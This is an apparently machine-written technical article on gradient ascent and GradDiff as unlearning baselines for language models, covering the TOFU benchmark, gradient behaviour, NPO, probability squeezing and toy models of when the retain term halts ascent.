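# Gradient ascent and GradDiff as unlearning baselines, and why some comparisons leave gradient ascent out

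## Background: what unlearning is meant to achieve and how the two baselines are defined

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. The simplest way to try this on a neural network is gradient ascent (GA), which runs ordinary training in reverse on the data the model should forget. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, does the same while also training on data the model should keep. Researchers now use both mostly as baselines, simple methods to compare new ones against, though some leave gradient ascent out of the comparison.

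### Why unlearn instead of retraining

Large language models memorise parts of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes extract them. For example, the chatbot Iruda drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*). Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give individuals a "right to be forgotten", which lets them demand the deletion of their data. Unlearning can also be used to remove copyrighted novels and knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization*), or mislabelled, poisoned and out-of-date examples (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*).

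Retraining the model from scratch without the data to be forgotten would ensure that the data had no influence on the weights. But training a large language model takes millions of dollars' worth of data and compute, as Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *TOFU*, and no provider can spend that again for each person who asks for data to be removed. Unlearning methods aim for roughly the same result with a short period of extra training.

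Researchers divide the original training data into a forget set, which holds the data to be unlearned, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The standard for success is a reference model retrained on the retain set alone. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives the strictest form of that standard. Because training involves chance, it yields a distribution over possible weights, and unlearning is exact if the weights it produces follow the same distribution as those from retraining. GA and GradDiff are approximate methods without this guarantee, and researchers usually judge them by comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of the retrained model.

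The reference model, retrained without the forget set, can still get much of that set right. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained an image classifier on the faces of ten celebrities and then retrained it without 100 images of one of them. The retrained classifier misidentified only 15.3% of the missing images, since it had other pictures of the same person to learn from. An unlearned model that failed on all 100 would have overshot. Overshooting is a problem for privacy because, as Liu and colleagues point out, random performance on a task can reveal that the model once learned the task and later had to forget it. For other purposes, more error is better. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that a developer removing a harmful bias wants the model never to reproduce the biased labels, even if a retrained model would. Gradient ascent pushes the error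 on the forget set as high as it can, so it suits removing bias better than protecting privacy.

Kurmanji and colleagues relay two objections to using a retrained model as the reference. One group of researchers showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost the same weights, so matching the reference's weights does not prove that a model has forgotten anything. Another argued that retraining with slightly different settings gives a different model, so a method that doesn't match one particular reference hasn't necessarily failed. The retrained model is still the usual standard, and TOFU, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on GA and GradDiff, depends on it.

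### The two objectives

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given x and the earlier tokens of y.

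Ordinary training minimises the next-token cross-entropy loss, which for an answer y to a prompt x is −log p(y | x). The loss is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability (about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9) and large when it gives it a low one (about 4.6 at 0.01). The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. A step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights, so the loss falls.

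Gradient ascent adds the gradient where descent would subtract it. This is the same as descending on the loss with its sign flipped, so the method has an objective to minimise like any other:

GA objective = mean over the forget set of log p(y | x)

Probabilities lie below 1, so the logarithm is negative, and it falls without limit as the answer becomes less likely. GradDiff keeps this expression and adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, multiplied by a weight λ:

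GradDiff objective = mean over the forget set of log p(y | x) + λ × mean over the retain set of −log p(y | x)

The GradDiff objective consists of a forget term and a retain term scaled by λ. The forget term is the gradient ascent (GA) objective, so GradDiff with λ at zero is GA. At any value of λ, the forget term has the same gradient as GA at the same model weights, so any claim about how large that gradient can get, or whether it shrinks, applies to both methods. When λ is not zero, GradDiff differs from GA because the retain term's gradient also affects the weights.

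Implementations differ slightly. Jang and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of a passage, while Maini and colleagues average it over the tokens of the answer so that long answers don't count more than short ones. Maini and colleagues set λ to 1 and draw one random retain example for each forget example, to keep computation proportional to the size of the forget set. A GradDiff run on a small forget set therefore trains on only a small sample of the retain set.

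Ascent is usually justified as a way to revert training. Descent on the forget set put the information into the weights, so ascent on the same examples should take it out. Zhang and colleagues rightly put "revert" in quotation marks and call the effect approximate. The original run computed each gradient at the model's current weights, on batches that mixed forget and retain examples. Ascent starts from the finished weights and uses the forget set alone, so its steps do not cancel the original ones. In the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that ascent starts a new training path rather than inverting the original one, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

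Kurmanji and colleagues describe an earlier unlearning method that stores every weight update during training and later subtracts the ones that involved the forgotten examples. The method needs a great deal of storage, and they warn that the result can be a poor approximation of a model that never made those updates, because all later training built on them.

### Where the methods came from, and what else people call them

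Gradient ascent came to language models from image classification, where Golatkar and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2019 under the name Negative Gradient. Their main text describes fine-tuning on the full dataset with the gradient reversed for the samples to forget, which is close to GradDiff, but the caption of their results table describes fine-tuning on the forget set only, which is GA. When the network had to forget one celebrity entirely, it misclassified every image of that person and made no errors on the retained training images, just like the retrained reference. However, its error stayed at zero on the forget set when it had to forget only 100 images of a person. The network also relearned forgotten data quickly, and Golatkar and colleagues infer from this that little information had been removed from the weights.

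Jang and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2022 and believed they were the first to unlearn specific token sequences in one. They only negated the training objective, so their method is GA without a retain term. They applied it to GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on 200-token passages that other researchers had found easy to extract. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it less well than an average passage it had never seen, a much more modest target than the highest possible loss. With this target, they reported little or no loss of general ability in the larger models. Forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, which they reduced by unlearning the passages in chunks.

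The origin of GradDiff is less certain. Maini and colleagues, who write out the objective for language models, credit it to the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, but the preprint of that paper does not contain it. The paper's method trains a separate temporary network for any task that the user may later want removed, and deletes the network on request. Some of the paper's baselines come closest to GradDiff, because they rehearse the remembered tasks while training the model to guess uniformly on the forgotten one. These baselines combine a forget term with a retain term, but the forget term trains the model towards a uniform guess, whereas gradient ascent moves it away from the right answer without setting a target. Liu and colleagues also criticise earlier work for making a model predict as wrongly as possible on removed data.

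Other papers credit GA and GradDiff differently. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes GA to a 2022 work by Thudi and colleagues and GradDiff to Jang and colleagues, although the latter's method has no retain term. Image papers call the same combination NegGrad+ and also disagree about its source. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) cites the same source for it as for SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, while *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. It seems safest to assign credit by what each paper contains. Golatkar and colleagues described the idea in words in 2019, and TOFU supplied the formula that language-model papers now use.

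These baselines also go by other names. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) defines NegGrad+ with a weight β, where 1 gives plain fine-tuning on the retain set and 0 gives pure ascent, which it calls NegGrad. NegGrad+ makes the same trade-off as GradDiff on a different scale. Zhang and colleagues use "GA+RT" for GA plus the retain loss, which is also GradDiff. *SOUL* (2024), which is about second-order optimisers, lists "FO-GA" and "FO-GradDiff", which appear to be the first-order versions.

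The abbreviation "GD" is the most confusing. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses it for a method whose forget term is GA, but elsewhere in machine learning it normally means gradient descent, the opposite operation. A reader who sees "GD" in a results table therefore has to check the formula. The phrase "GA-based" is broader and also covers methods such as TOFU's KL minimisation, which has the GA forget term but a different retain term, a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

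### TOFU, the shared test

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from this dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. Llama-2-7B's score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

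The task is then to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs. The retrained reference is the same base model fine-tuned on the remaining pairs only. Producing it takes little compute because the pretraining isn't repeated, so a direct comparison is practical. The setup is less realistic, however, because the facts enter the model in a brief fine-tuning stage and the person doing the unlearning knows exactly which examples belong in each set.

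One of the two scores TOFU reports is model utility, which summarises performance on three sets of questions outside the forget set, covering the retained fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts. For each set, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased true answer. A low truth ratio indicates that the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones on average.

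The researchers rescale these nine numbers to run from 0 to 1 and take their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08. A model utility of zero therefore means that at least one component has collapsed, but not necessarily all of them. Some papers that report "model utility" on TOFU compute it differently. Kim and colleagues, for instance, use a plain average of word-overlap scores, so their figures are not directly comparable with the original ones.

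Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the reference on the forget set. Each model yields one truth ratio per forget question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of these ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. On the 10% split, it is around 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for Llama-2-7B before any unlearning. By convention, a value above 0.05 means that the test cannot distinguish the unlearned model from one that never saw the data.

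That threshold is easier to pass on a small forget set. By Maini and colleagues' formula, a model can pass at the 0.05 level with a gap of up to about 0.30 between the two curves when each has 40 points, but only up to about 0.10 when each has 400. A pass on the 1% split is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than a pass on the 10% split.

A broken model can also score high on forget quality. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign similarly tiny probabilities to true and false answers, and so have truth ratios like those of the reference model. Only its low utility then shows that it is broken. The warning applies especially to gradient ascent, and it means that forget quality and utility should be read together.

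### What a baseline is for

Maini and colleagues included GA and GradDiff among four methods that they call weak. They chose simple, popular algorithms to show how hard the task is and to give later work a baseline to beat. If a more elaborate method cannot outperform GA, which only flips the sign of the training loss, its added complexity has no benefit.

GA and GradDiff differ only in the retain term, so a comparison that runs both under the same settings shows what that term contributes. Negative preference optimization (NPO), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the GA forget term with one that is bounded below and whose gradient fades as forgetting proceeds. As one of its settings approaches zero, the NPO loss becomes the GA loss, up to a constant. The natural baseline is therefore GA for NPO alone and GradDiff for NPO with a retain term. If a paper compares NPO plus a retain term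 with GA alone, readers cannot tell whether the new forget term or the retain term produced the difference.

All of this assumes that the baseline was run fairly. Maini and colleagues tried three learning rates and used one of them for all four of their methods, with five passes over the forget set in batches of 32. This gives roughly six weight updates on the 1% split and about sixty on the 10% split. Because GA's objective has no lowest value, the number and size of the updates largely determine the result, so a published GA score reflects the stopping point as much as the method.

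## What the gradient ascent objective does as an answer becomes improbable

GA's results depend heavily on when training stops because GA does not slow down as the answer becomes improbable. This is due to the gradient of log p(y | x), the forget term that GA shares with GradDiff.

### The push on the logits

It is easiest to start with a single token. Let z be the logits, p the probabilities that the softmax makes from them, and y the correct token, which the model should forget. By the definition of the softmax,

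log p_y = z_y − log(sum over all tokens v of exp z_v)

Raising z_y by a small amount raises the first part by that amount and the second part by p_y times that amount, so the derivative with respect to z_y is 1 − p_y. Raising the logit of another token v changes only the second part, and the derivative is −p_v. With one entry per token, this gives

gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits = e_y − p

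where e_y is the vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. For the three-token vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first token as the one to forget, the gradient is about (0.33, −0.24, −0.09). GA subtracts a multiple of this vector. The correct token's logit falls, and the other logits rise in proportion to the probabilities those tokens already have.

The entry for the correct token, 1 − p, is the strength of the push on its logit.

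| Probability of the correct token | Loss, −log p | Push on its logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Gradient ascent's gradient on the answer's logit is smallest at the start, when the model still assigns the answer a high probability, and its size grows towards 1 as that probability falls. Ordinary training uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, so it raises the probability towards 1, where the gradient shrinks and training slows down by itself. Gradient ascent doesn't slow down this way because it lowers the probability.

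Someone reading the model's answers would hardly notice a token's probability falling from one in a thousand to one in a million, since the token almost never appears in either case. GA keeps pushing the probability down at nearly full strength throughout that range and beyond it. Going from one in a million to one in a billion takes about as much change in the logits as going from one in a thousand to one in a million.

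GA also does not slow down when it passes the point where it should stop. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a retrained Llama-3.2-1B reference for TOFU's 10% split. At the point in each answer where this model was least certain, its average log-odds for the correct token were −5.73, a probability of about 0.3%. At that probability, GA still pushes downwards with a strength of 0.997. Zhang and colleagues accordingly expect ascent to bring a model closer to the retrained reference at first and then carry it past.

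### From logits to weights

The length of the logit gradient never exceeds √2. Its entries for the wrong tokens add up to 1 − p in absolute value, so its length is at most √2 × (1 − p). When p is near 0, the length is close to √2 if the model puts nearly all of the remaining probability on one wrong token, and close to 1 if that probability is spread thinly over many tokens.

However, training changes the logits only by changing the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is the logit gradient multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The bound that Yin and colleagues give for GradDiff's forget term is therefore √2 times the size of those derivatives, which the softmax does not limit.

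The same derivatives determine how much unlearning one answer disturbs another. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) expresses the change in a model's predictions for one prompt, after a small training step on a different prompt, as a product of three factors. The first is the logit gradient on the trained prompt, and the second depends only on the model's current predictions for the other prompt. The third, the empirical neural tangent kernel, multiplies the network's derivatives on the two prompts together, and so measures how similarly the network treats them. If the kernel is near zero, even a large logit gradient on the forgotten answer leaves predictions for the other prompt almost unchanged, but if the kernel is large, unlearning the answer damages those predictions too.

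GA's gradient at the logits stays bounded as a token becomes improbable, but it doesn't shrink. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write GA's weight gradient as 1/p times the gradient of p, and they hold the factor 1/p mainly responsible for GA's excessive unlearning. The formula is correct, and at a probability of 0.000001 that factor is a million, but the gradient of p shrinks as well. With respect to the logits it equals p × (e_y − p), so the 1/p cancels and leaves e_y − p. Wang and colleagues propose multiplying each token's term by a power of its own probability. This makes sense whether the gradient grows or only fails to shrink, because the weighting makes it fade along with the probability.

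Their measurements do show how differently the weight gradient can behave. They tracked the "G-effect", the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of a performance measure, which was the ordinary loss by default. If both losses use the same averaging, these two gradients are equal and opposite on the forget set, so the G-effect is minus the squared length of GA's weight gradient. With Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% split, the G-effect fell from about 0 to about −350,000, which implies a gradient length of almost 600, and later returned close to zero.

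The logit gradient has a norm of at most √2 per token, so it cannot produce a peak that high without large derivatives inside the network. It also cannot explain the later fall, since it stays near its maximum while the answers remain improbable. The output layer's G-effect, however, stayed large. That layer is linear, so its gradient is the logit gradient times the layer's input, and it shrinks only if the input shrinks or the gradients from different examples cancel out.

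### Three properties of a forget loss

Researchers often explain GA's damage by pointing out that its objective is unbounded below. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, argue that such an objective gives the model no incentive to preserve anything of its original behaviour. That is true, but a lower bound would not supply the incentive either, because a loss can approach its floor while the model loses every other ability. It helps to consider three properties separately:

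- **Bounded below:** the objective has a floor that its value cannot pass.
- **Bounded logit gradient:** the push from any one token has a maximum strength.
- **Vanishing gradient:** the push shrinks towards zero as the forgotten answer becomes improbable.

A function that falls without limit may or may not have a slope that fades. As t grows, −t falls at a constant slope, while −log(1 + t) falls more and more slowly. GA resembles −t. Once the correct token is improbable, log p is roughly the token's logit minus a quantity that barely depends on that logit, so lowering the logit keeps reducing log p at a nearly constant rate, without limit.

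Each small descent step lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the gradient's squared length, so an objective with a floor cannot keep a steady gradient indefinitely. The gradient can still be large early on, when a few steps may do most of the harm.

| Forget loss | Bounded below? | Bounded logit gradient? | Does the push fade as the forgotten token's probability nears zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
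| GA, and GradDiff's forget term | No | Yes, at most √2 per token | No, it approaches 1 |
| NPO | Yes, by 0 | Yes, at most twice GA's | Yes, roughly as p to the power β |
| JensUn | Yes, by 0 | Yes | Yes, at least as fast as p |
| UNDIAL | Yes | Yes | No, it reverses direction |

JensUn and UNDIAL, unlike GA, train the model towards a specified output. JensUn, which Singh and colleagues propose, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output and a refusal such as "No idea". This divergence is a bounded measure of how far apart two distributions are. UNDIAL trains the model towards the original model's predictions with the forgotten token's logit lowered.

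For UNDIAL, Yin and colleagues derive a gradient of p − q on the forgotten token's logit, where p is the token's probability under the model and q is its probability under the target. They group UNDIAL with GradDiff because neither gradient vanishes at zero probability. This is correct, but when p is below q, UNDIAL raises the token's probability again, while GradDiff's forget term keeps lowering it.

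Singh and colleagues prove that JensUn's gradient is close to zero at the start of unlearning, whereas the ordinary loss towards the same refusal starts with a gradient near its maximum. The probability in this result is that of the refusal token, which is improbable at the start, not that of the forgotten token. Their proof also gives the gradient for every other token, which implies that the gradient for a forgotten token is at most about 0.35 times that token's probability.

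Yin and colleagues add that GA has no stationary point, meaning no setting of the weights at which training could settle. This is clear at the logits for a single answer, because e_y − p is zero only if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, which a softmax with finite logits never does. The claim is less certain for the weights of a full network, where the derivatives could cancel or shrink.

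### How NPO makes the push fade

NPO compares the model with its own state before unlearning. Let π be the probability of a whole forget answer under the current model and π_ref its probability under the original model. (NPO papers call the original model the "reference model", which is not the same as the retrained reference.) With a positive setting β, the loss is

NPO loss = (2/β) × mean over the forget set of log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

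As π falls towards zero, the logarithm approaches log 1, which is 0, so the loss cannot fall below 0. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the expression would be twice the GA objective plus a constant, and could fall without limit.

Differentiating the loss gives the GA gradient for each answer multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start of training, π equals π_ref and W is 1, so NPO's first step is the same as GA's under plain gradient descent. After that, W falls as the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), falls. With β = 0.1, W is about 0.54 at a log-ratio of −10, 0.24 at −20, 0.013 at −50 and 0.00009 at −100. At −100, NPO has almost stopped training on that answer, while GA still applies the full gradient.

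The log-ratio is summed over the tokens of an answer, so it can reach −100 without any single token becoming extremely improbable. In a 50-token answer, −100 is an average fall of 2 in log-probability per token, for example from a probability of 0.98 to about 0.13. Yin and colleagues note that NPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same weight. If one token becomes extremely improbable, NPO therefore stops lowering the probability of the other tokens too, including those that the model still predicts with confidence.

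Singh and colleagues point out that the NPO loss has no upper bound, and connect this with the careful tuning that NPO needs. But W is always below 2, so however large the loss becomes, an answer's gradient is less than twice the one GA would give it.

NPO turns into GA as β approaches zero. If r is the log-ratio, then (π/π_ref)^β equals exp(βr), which is close to 1 + βr when β is small. The logarithm in the NPO loss, log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β), is then about log 2 + βr/2, and multiplying by 2/β gives (2/β) log 2 + r. The first term is constant and r is log π minus a constant, so only log π is left to minimize, which is the GA objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients also converge. At a log-ratio of −100, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raises W from 0.00009 to 0.95. An NPO run with a very small β is therefore almost a GA run, and NPO results mean little without the value of β.

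### How fast each method moves away

Once the correct answer is improbable, GA lowers its logit by about the same amount at every step, while NPO's steps shrink exponentially as the logit falls. If training on one example at this stage continues for ten times as many steps, GA lowers the logit about ten times as far in total, but NPO lowers it only about 2.3/β further. That is 2.3 at β = 1 and 23 at β = 0.1, so a small β delays the slowdown considerably.

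Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two labels. They assume that:

- there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and the inputs are linearly independent;
- the starting weights and the lengths of the inputs stay within fixed limits;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with a dot product between any two of at most a constant divided by the number of forget examples;
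- training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed step size.

With n forget examples, step size η and t steps, the distance from the starting model then lies within these limits:

GA: between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n

NPO: between C₁√n × log(C₂ηt/n + 1) and C₁√n × log(C₃ηt/n + 1)

The constants differ between the two lines and do not depend on t. NPO's constants depend on β, and its result also requires a step size of at most 1. GA moves away linearly in the number of steps and NPO logarithmically, which Zhang and colleagues describe as exponentially slower. NPO still moves away without limit, and no finite weights reach the lower bound of its loss in this setting.

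The theorem's distance is the total change in the model's logits on the forget inputs, and there is no retain set. The theorem therefore does not prove that GA damages even the linear model, let alone a transformer. In a linear model, every GA step is a weighted sum of the forget inputs, so an input orthogonal to all of them would keep the same prediction however much the weights changed. Catastrophic collapse requires overlap between what the model forgets and what it should keep, which the theorem does not address.

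The assumptions also fit language models poorly. TOFU's questions about any one author share names and phrasing, so they are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal. A transformer's internal representations also change during training, whereas the inputs to a logistic regression stay fixed.

The optimiser also affects how far the weights move. In their language-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size. Rescaling the whole loss by a constant therefore has almost no effect, and even a very large gradient moves each weight only a limited distance per step. Steps still shrink when the gradient becomes small relative to that average, so NPO should keep some of its advantage. The theorem's rates do not apply directly to AdamW, so although the theorem is a good reason to expect NPO to be more stable than GA, the size of the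 difference has to be measured in training runs.

### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the forgotten token loses must go to other tokens. GA raises each wrong token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely wrong token gets the largest increase.

Suppose there are four tokens and GA should remove D, which is already improbable. Subtracting the gradient from the logits with a step size of 1 gives these probabilities:

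| Token | Start | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| D (to forget) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but A's rose by 0.37. Nearly all of that gain came from B and C, which GA was not supposed to suppress. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a classifier with a softmax output, they prove that the targeted label's probability falls and that the most likely other label's probability rises. They also say the effect tends to be stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few labels, as pretrained language models commonly do, and when the targeted label is already unlikely.

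The effect of a step depends heavily on the answer's starting probability. If D begins at 0.9 and A, B and C begin at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, one step raises all three. GA usually starts from a memorised answer, so its first steps do relatively little harm of this kind. As GA lowers that answer's probability, the model moves into the range where squeezing is severe and the push is close to its maximum.

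Ren and Sutherland developed this analysis mainly to explain direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. NPO is DPO without the favoured response. They found that during DPO every response they tracked became less probable, including the favoured one. They concluded that the lost probability had moved to whatever output was already most likely, and that this might also lead a model to repeat phrases. A later work, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), applies the analysis to gradient ascent in general and names machine unlearning as one case.

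In unlearning, squeezing could produce repetitive text. At each position in a forget answer, GA lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of the most likely alternative, which will often be a common word or a punctuation mark. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so this boost can carry over to unrelated text. If one token becomes the most likely in many contexts, the model produces it, adds it to the context for the next prediction, and may produce it again. GA also lowers the probability of the ordinary words in an answer along with the names and dates, which could make the output ungrammatical too.

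This effect could explain the repeated words and gibberish that Zhang and colleagues describe in the output of GA-based methods, but a model may also produce nonsense when its weights have moved far enough in almost any direction. A direct test would track the next-token probabilities during ascent to see whether they concentrate on a few tokens. Ren and Sutherland also caution that the effect is more complicated in real training, where each token depends on earlier ones and some examples raise probabilities while others lower them.

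Damping the gradient limits squeezing but does not change which tokens gain probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing in DPO to rejected responses that are already improbable and whose gradient DPO does not reduce enough. GA has no such damping. NPO damps its gradient heavily, but for any one answer that gradient points in the same direction as GA's, so NPO squeezes probability onto the same tokens and differs mainly in stopping sooner. JensUn and UNDIAL instead use targets that specify where the probability should go.

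## When the retain term in GradDiff stops the ascent, and when it does not

GradDiff keeps GA's forget term unchanged, so that term can still fall without limit and its gradient does not fade. The retain term can oppose this gradient, but it does not by itself bound the objective from below. The retain loss is never negative, so it can offset the fall only by rising, which happens only if the weight changes that suppress the forgotten answer also make the retained answers less likely. How far the retain term restrains the ascent therefore depends on how much the forget and retain sets rely on the same parts of the model.

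### A model with two examples

A logistic model with one forget example and one retain example is small enough to solve by hand. The calculation here is an original illustration and does not come from the literature. If an example has logit z, the model gives its correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). With f as the forget logit and r as the retain logit, GradDiff minimises

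−log(1 + e^(−f)) + λ × log(1 + e^(−r))

Suppose each logit has its own weight. Training then lowers f forever and raises r. By the time f reaches −20, the forget loss is about 20 and the forgotten answer has a probability of about two in a billion. The objective has no minimum, and increasing λ doesn't change that, because λ multiplies a term that does not contain f. The ascent does not harm the retained answer, though, which only becomes more likely. The same thing can happen in a larger linear model whenever some forget input is not a weighted sum of the retain inputs, because the weights can then move in a direction that changes that input's logit but leaves every retain logit unchanged.

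Now suppose that the two examples share a single weight θ, so that the forget logit is θ and the retain logit is θ/2. The slope of the objective is

1/(1 + e^θ) − (λ/2)/(1 + e^(θ/2))

Gradient descent lowers θ where this slope is positive and raises θ where it is negative, which gives the following outcomes:

| λ | Starting θ | Where θ goes | Forget answer | Retain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1.76 | Falls without limit | Probability goes to 0 | Probability goes to 0 |
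| 1 | Above 1.76 | Rises without limit | Becomes more likely | Becomes more likely |
| 2.2 | Below −0.46 | Settles at −4.3 | Probability of 1.3% | Probability of 10% |
| 2.2 | Above −0.46 | Rises without limit | Becomes more likely | Becomes more likely |
| 3 | Anywhere | Rises without limit | Becomes more likely | Becomes more likely |

With λ = 1 and θ starting below 1.76, the retain term opposes the ascent at every step but is too weak to stop it. At θ = −20, the forget loss is about 20 and the retain loss about 10, so the objective is about −10 and still falling. With λ = 3, the retain term outweighs the ascent everywhere, and the model forgets nothing, whatever its starting point. Training can settle at a finite weight only if λ is between 2 and about 2.41, and even then only if the forget answer starts with a probability below a threshold, which is 39% for λ = 2.2.

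In the second row of the table, GradDiff strengthens the answer it should remove. This happens when θ is above 1.76, which corresponds to a forget probability of 85%. At that point the model has memorised the answer so well that GA's gradient on it, 1 − p, is small. The retained answer is less certain and still has a sizeable gradient, so the retain term determines the direction of the update.

The threshold is 2 because, when θ is far below zero, both losses grow linearly and the retain loss grows half as fast as the forget loss. The retain term therefore needs a λ above 2 to outweigh the forget term. If the retain logit moved only a tenth as much as the forget logit, λ would have to exceed 10. Weaker sharing makes the ascent harder to stop, but the ascent also does less damage for each unit of forgetting.

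The objective can therefore be unbounded without utility collapsing. It falls without limit both with separate weights and with the shared weight at λ = 1, but the model loses the retained answer only when the weight is shared. Collapse requires shared parameters, and a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Because it has billions of them, some directions may well suppress a forget answer and spare the retain set, but gradient descent follows the steepest direction, which may not be one of these.

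The retain term also protects only the model's performance on the retain examples. In TOFU, these examples are all about fictitious authors. A change in the weights could damage the model's knowledge of real authors without affecting its answers on the retain examples, and no value of λ would correct for that.

### When ascent leads away from the retrained model

Even if the retain term stops the ascent, the model may not end up close to the retrained reference. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that methods combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set often end up further from that reference than the original model was. They attribute this to statistical dependence between the two sets.

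If a forget set is drawn at random from the training data, a model retrained without it should be as accurate on that set as on test data. For a forget set of size m, the probability that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2mε²). With 500 examples and a gap of ten percentage points, that is about 0.00009. A method that drives forget accuracy well below test accuracy therefore overshoots the retrained model. This argument is weaker for TOFU, which removes everything about an author at once, so the retrained model has little from which to infer the answers.

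For the main theorem, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use a linear classifier whose training examples fall into separate groups. Each group has its own weight w, which is also the logit of the correct label for every example in the group. Forget and retain examples in the same group are thus interchangeable, and no change in the weights can affect one without the other. The objective is the mean retain loss minus the mean forget loss, which is GradDiff with λ = 1, plus a ridge penalty proportional to the squared weights. To make the equations solvable, they replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss, e^(−w). The weight at which each kind of training settles then satisfies

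w × e^w = c / (ridge strength)

where c depends on the kind of training:

- **Original training:** the group's share of the full dataset.
- **Retraining:** the group's share of the retain set.
- **Descent-ascent:** the group's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

Putting numbers into these formulas shows what the theorem covers. Take 1,000 examples, of which the model should forget 100, and a ridge strength of 0.01. One group contains 90 of the 900 retain examples, and the number of forget examples in it varies:

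| Forget examples in the group | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.81 | 1.75 | No minimum: falls without limit |

With five forget examples in the group, the group makes up 9.5% of the full dataset but 10% of the retain set. Retraining therefore raises the group's weight slightly, while descent-ascent lowers it. Because the two solutions lie on opposite sides of the original model, even the first small step of descent-ascent moves away from the retrained model, and early stopping cannot help. By the theorem, this happens for a range of group compositions, which in this example runs from one to ten forget examples. At ten, the forget set has the same make-up as the retain set, so retraining changes nothing, but descent-ascent reduces the group's weight to zero.

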